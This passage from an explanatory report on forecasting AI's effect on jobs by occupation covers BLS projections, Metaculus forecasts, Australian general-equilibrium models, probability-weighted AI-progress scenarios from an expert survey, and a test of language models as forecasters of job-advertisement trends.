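The rule assumes that the errors are unrelated and that no forecast is too high or too low on average. Neither assumption quite holds for occupations. For example, if BLS underestimates the growth of hospitals, it will probably underestimate job growth for both nurses and orderlies. A fuller version of the rule accounts for such correlations, but there are too few past projections to estimate them well for 831 occupations.

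### When the total is uncertain

Forcing the forecasts to add up to a fixed total can also make them worse. If AI reduces employment overall, some of the 1.3 million office jobs won't reappear anywhere, and adding them to other occupations would make the forecasts for those occupations too high.

The remedy is to treat the total as another forecast with its own error variance. If the total of 100 in the example has an error variance of 25, as much as the three occupations combined, the occupation forecasts rise to 40.4, 36.6 and 20.5, which closes only half of the gap, and the total falls to 97.5 to match their sum.

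Forecasters on Metaculus expect fewer jobs than the official projection. Its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* collects predictions from anyone who signs up. On December 5, 2026, the median forecast was that US employment would fall by 2.2% between 2025 and 2035, while BLS projected growth of 3.5%. The difference is about 9.7 million jobs, based on BLS's count for 2025. But the forecasters were very unsure. They gave a 25% chance of a fall of more than 11.3% and a 25% chance of growth above 4.5%, so BLS's figure is within the middle half of their forecast range.

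Metaculus treats the BLS projection as a rough picture of a future with little AI, and argues that AI is the main reason its own forecasts are lower. Its forecasters' other answers only partly support that explanation. They expect employment would grow by 0.7% if AI stayed at about its 2026 level. Further AI progress therefore accounts for about 2.9 of the 5.7 percentage points between the Metaculus forecast and the BLS projection. The rest could come from the spread of existing AI or from causes unrelated to AI.

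### Models of the whole economy

Reconciliation makes the numbers add up, but it doesn't explain in economic terms why a displaced clerk would end up in one occupation rather than another. A computable general equilibrium (CGE) model is meant to explain this by representing an economy's industries, workers and consumers as a system of equations in which prices and wages adjust to balance supply and demand.

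The Australian government's skills agency used such a model, developed at Victoria University in Melbourne, to estimate the effects of generative AI. Jobs and Skills Australia's *Our Gen AI Transition* (2025) explains how exposure scores enter the model, which has 124 industries and 97 occupations:

1. Each occupation gets two scores, based on GPT-4's ratings of its tasks. One is for automation and the other is for augmentation.
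2. A statistical distribution converts the scores into the largest share of tasks that AI could eventually automate or assist. It assumes that AI suits a few tasks extremely well and most tasks much less.
3. Without AI, the model reproduces the agency's existing employment projections.
4. The modelers then move tasks from people to AI along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, faster in the 2030s, and reaching the full potential by 2050.

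On average, the model assumes that AI will eventually automate 13% of tasks and assist with about 55%. The three scenarios differ in when AI use reaches half of its potential:

| Scenario | Augmentation reaches half | Automation reaches half |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 8 years | 8 years |
| Health, education and public administration lag | 8 years, or 12 in those sectors | 8 years, or 12 in those sectors |
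| Augmentation first | 5 years | 10 years |

In all three scenarios, employment keeps growing, but at first more slowly than in the existing projections. It later catches up and is above them by 2050. The slowdown is sharpest when augmentation and automation happen together.

In Jobs and Skills Australia's model, the occupations that lose the most jobs by 2050, compared with projections without AI, are general clerks, receptionists, bookkeepers and accounting clerks, sales and marketing professionals, and a group that combines business analysts with programmers. Cleaners, nurses and midwives, business administration managers, construction and mining laborers, and hospitality workers gain the most. Clerks lose jobs and managers gain them, as in Levanon's US data. But programmers also lose jobs in the model, whereas BLS expects US computer employment to grow.

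Cleaners and laborers gain because AI makes the economy larger without doing much of their work. An exposure score alone would show how little AI affects a cleaner's tasks but miss that demand for cleaners might rise.

The agency says the scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts. The model treats AI as free, which exaggerates the gains. It assumes that all the time AI saves turns into displaced labor, and it leaves out new kinds of work, which probably makes the dip too deep. It also assumes that no other country adopts AI. The adoption dates are assumptions too, so the model can't be used to predict when the dip will happen.

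A newer model from the same university drops the assumption that AI is free. Lennox and Dixon (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Change in Australia*, let employers choose the cheapest of three ways to do each task: a worker alone, a worker with AI, or equipment with AI. If automation were the only way to use AI, the share of an occupation's tasks that workers kept would be:

share kept by workers = exp(−(κ/c)^α)

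Here κ is larger for occupations with higher exposure scores, c is the cost of the equipment and AI relative to the worker's wage, and α is smaller when AI's usefulness varies more from task to task. With κ at 0.5 and α at 2, employers automate 22% of the tasks if the equipment and AI cost as much as the worker, 63% if they cost half as much, and 6% if they cost twice as much. The amount of automation at a given exposure score can therefore vary widely with the price of AI.

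In their main simulation, AI assists with 46.7% of the tasks people did before and automates 9.1%. GDP rises by 29.8% in the long run. Lower-skilled office occupations lose jobs and many manual occupations gain them, but these shifts are modest compared with the changes in what people do within each job.

The model can't show whether AI reduces total employment, because it fixes the number of workers and gives each of them a job. Dixon and Lennox described an earlier simulation, which used different exposure scores, in The Conversation's *These jobs will thrive* (2025). In that simulation, total employment changed little, but unemployment was higher while employers adopted AI. The three exercises come from the same modeling center, so their agreement is weak evidence that jobs will recover.

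The direction of the shift matches early Australian data. DEWR, the country's employment department, found that employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 5.6% between November 2022 and February 2026, compared with 9.5% in the least exposed fifth. The UK Government's *AI Skills for Life and Work* is a similar exercise, but it starts from existing projections to 2035 and adjusts them using trends in AI patents and job vacancies instead of a full model of the economy.

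### Averaging over scenarios

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a single projection for each occupation, on the assumption that technology keeps its historical pace. A forecaster who doubts this can make one projection for each plausible pace of AI progress and average them by probability:

average = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + …

where p is the probability of a scenario and x is the projection for it. Each scenario needs its own total employment, since fast progress may leave fewer jobs to share out. If the occupations add up within every scenario, their averages also add up.

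The probabilities have to come from somebody's judgment. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) how capable AI would be by the end of 2030. They described three scenarios:

- Slow: AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
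- Moderate: AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- Rapid: AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, including the work of all freelance software engineers, customer service agents and paralegals.

An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, reports that AI experts gave moderate or rapid progress a combined 62%, almost the same as the economists' 61%.

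Software developers can serve as an example. Suppose that BLS's projection of 10.2% growth by 2035 holds if progress is slow or moderate, and that rapid progress would cut their employment by half. The 50% cut is invented, but it is close to the 53% fall in the earlier example where AI saved 90% of the labor and demand was strong. The average forecast then depends on the probability of rapid progress:

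| Whose probability | Rapid progress | Average forecast for developers | Spread between the scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 12.6% | +2.6% | 20 points |
| Economists | 14.0% | +1.8% | 21 points |
| General public | 18.1% | −0.7% | 23 points |
| Someone who thinks it as likely as not | 50% | −19.9% | 30 points |

(The spread is a standard deviation.)

Even a 14% chance of rapid progress removes most of the growth that BLS projects. At about 17%, the average forecast is no growth. Economists disagree about the probability by enough to change the forecast. A quarter of them put it at 6.7% or less, and another quarter at 20% or more.

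The 14% is probably too low now. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and a separate panel that answered in February already gave rapid progress a higher probability. AI has advanced quickly since then.

A forecaster should publish the scenarios as well as the average. In this example, employment either grows by 10% or halves, so the average of 1.8% growth describes neither scenario. A student might accept a career with slow growth but not one with a one-in-seven chance of losing half its jobs.

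The spread in the table is also too small, because it treats the projection for each scenario as exact. The full calculation is:

spread² = p₁[σ₁² + (x₁ − average)²] + p₂[σ₂² + (x₂ − average)²] + …

where σ is the typical error within a scenario. If projections for developers typically missed by 20 points in both scenarios, the spread with the economists' probability would be 29 points instead of 21.

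In the survey, uncertainty within scenarios was far larger than the differences between them. The median economist expected 59.2% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050 if AI progress was slow, and 55.0% if it was rapid. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* gives 57.0% for moderate progress. Weighted by probability, the three forecasts average 57.6%, compared with the economists' direct forecast of 58.3%. Only about 4% of the total variance in their forecasts for 2050 came from differences between scenarios. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty, and about 40% of the total was disagreement about what would happen in the same scenario.

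Better forecasts of AI progress would therefore remove only a small part of the uncertainty about jobs. Economists who agree about how capable AI will be still disagree about how quickly companies will adopt it and how much new work will appear. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that some of this disagreement may still be about AI, because two people could imagine different versions of "rapid" progress. The survey also showed respondents past data on each question, which may have kept their forecasts close to past trends.

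### What experts expect for each occupation

Karger and colleagues also asked for forecasts of employment in 43 groups of occupations. Each person ranked ten of the groups by expected growth between 2025 and 2030 and marked those they expected to shrink. Most economists expected fewer clerks, machine operators and assemblers, and more health professionals and personal care workers. Asking them to assume rapid AI progress hardly changed the order.

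These expectations were unrelated to the exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, and so was the change in each occupation's forecast under rapid AI progress. If economists thought of exposure as the main way AI affects jobs, faster progress should have lowered their forecasts most for the most exposed occupations. But only about 16 of the 69 economists in the final sample saw each occupation, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

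Metaculus asks for the size of the change. The table shows some of its forecasts for 2035, as they stood on December 5, 2026:

| Change in jobs, 2025–35 | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses | +1.4% | +11.8% | +28.7% |
| Engineers | −8.0% | +4.9% | +22.8% |
| K–12 teachers | −13.1% | −3.3% | +4.3% |
| Lawyers and law clerks | −19.0% | −5.2% | +7.8% |
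| Laborers and movers | −22.6% | −6.5% | +6.5% |
| Financial specialists | −26.8% | −9.7% | +3.6% |
| Software developers | −31.8% | −10.4% | +4.9% |

The forecasters disagree with BLS most sharply about software developers. BLS projects 10.2% growth, while the forecasters see less than a one-in-four chance of at least half that growth. In the two-scenario example, the average forecast would match the forecasters' median if rapid progress had a probability of about 34%. The disagreement could therefore come entirely from BLS's assumption about the pace of technology, without either side being wrong about how software companies work.

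The forecasts follow exposure scores for lawyers, financial specialists and developers, but not for every occupation. Forecasters expect only a mild decline for teachers, despite their high exposure scores, because they think schools and parents will want a person in the classroom. Warehouse workers have low scores, but forecasters expect robots to take over some of their work by 2035. Scores based on language models leave out robots, so the warehouse forecast adds information that neither the scores nor past trends contain.

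The forecasts and the exposure scores don't confirm each other where they agree, because forecasters may have relied on the scores. Metaculus used exposure research to choose the occupations and shows the scores on the same site. Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* reported from the first round that the most exposed occupations would shrink by 17.2% and the least exposed would grow by 4.6%. These seem to be the groups that the site's notes define as the three occupations with the lowest forecasts and the three with the highest, and groups chosen that way always differ, whether or not exposure matters.

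The same calculation with the December figures gives a 9.6% fall for the bottom three occupations and 6.9% growth for the top three, so the forecasts for the bottom three have become less pessimistic. New forecasters may have joined, or the same ones may have changed their minds.

Between 48 and 61 people answered the 2035 question for each occupation in the table. Metaculus combines their answers into a median that gives recent answers more weight. Its forecasts have been accurate on other subjects, but it warns that these questions look further ahead than most. Forecasters answer for each occupation separately, and their answers don't have to add up to the forecast for total employment.

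### Language models as forecasters

A language model could read the same evidence as the experts and produce a forecast for every occupation in minutes. Osborn, Valecha and colleagues (2025) tested three models in *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs*, using an index of job advertisements on the website Indeed in 55 sectors and World Economic Forum estimates of AI-related jobs in ten sectors. They gave the models a few years of numbers to continue, and compared the results with a simple moving average, which predicts the mean of the three latest values.

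The table gives the average squared error when the two better models continued the series directly, so lower is better:

| Test | Moving average | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job advertisements, yearly, 2024–25 | 1,525 | 821 | 860 |
| Job advertisements, quarterly, 2024–25 | 526 | 1,206 | 1,667 |
| AI-related jobs, 2023–24 | 2,572 | 1,881 | 1,800 |
| AI-related jobs, 2020–24 | 1,537 | 838 | 850 |

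The models beat the moving average on yearly advertisements but lost to it on quarterly ones, although both tests cover the same period. Much of the difference probably comes from how far back each moving average goes. The yearly one covers three years, reaching back to 2021, when the job market was very different, while the quarterly one covers three quarters, reaching back only to spring 2023. On the quarterly test, the moving average typically missed by about 23 points on the index and GPT-4o mini by about 35 (the square roots of their mean squared errors).

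The wins on AI-related jobs are less impressive than they look because the models' training data ran to late 2023, so they may have memorized some of the figures they were supposed to predict. Osborn and colleagues suspect this is why the models did better on the five-year test than on the two-year one.

Small changes to the instructions had large effects. When the researchers asked for growth multipliers instead of values, a few answers were so extreme that GPT-4o mini's average squared error on quarterly advertisements rose above 10²⁹. The models forecast advertisements better when told to answer as a human resources manager than as a policy researcher. Asking them to list relevant events first helped in some tests and hurt in others.

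All three models date from 2024 and two were small even then, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. A stronger model is harder to test on the past, because its training data may include the number of jobs each occupation had in 2024. Its forecasts for 2035 would avoid that problem, but they wouldn't be independent of the other methods, since the model was probably trained on both the BLS projections and the exposure studies.
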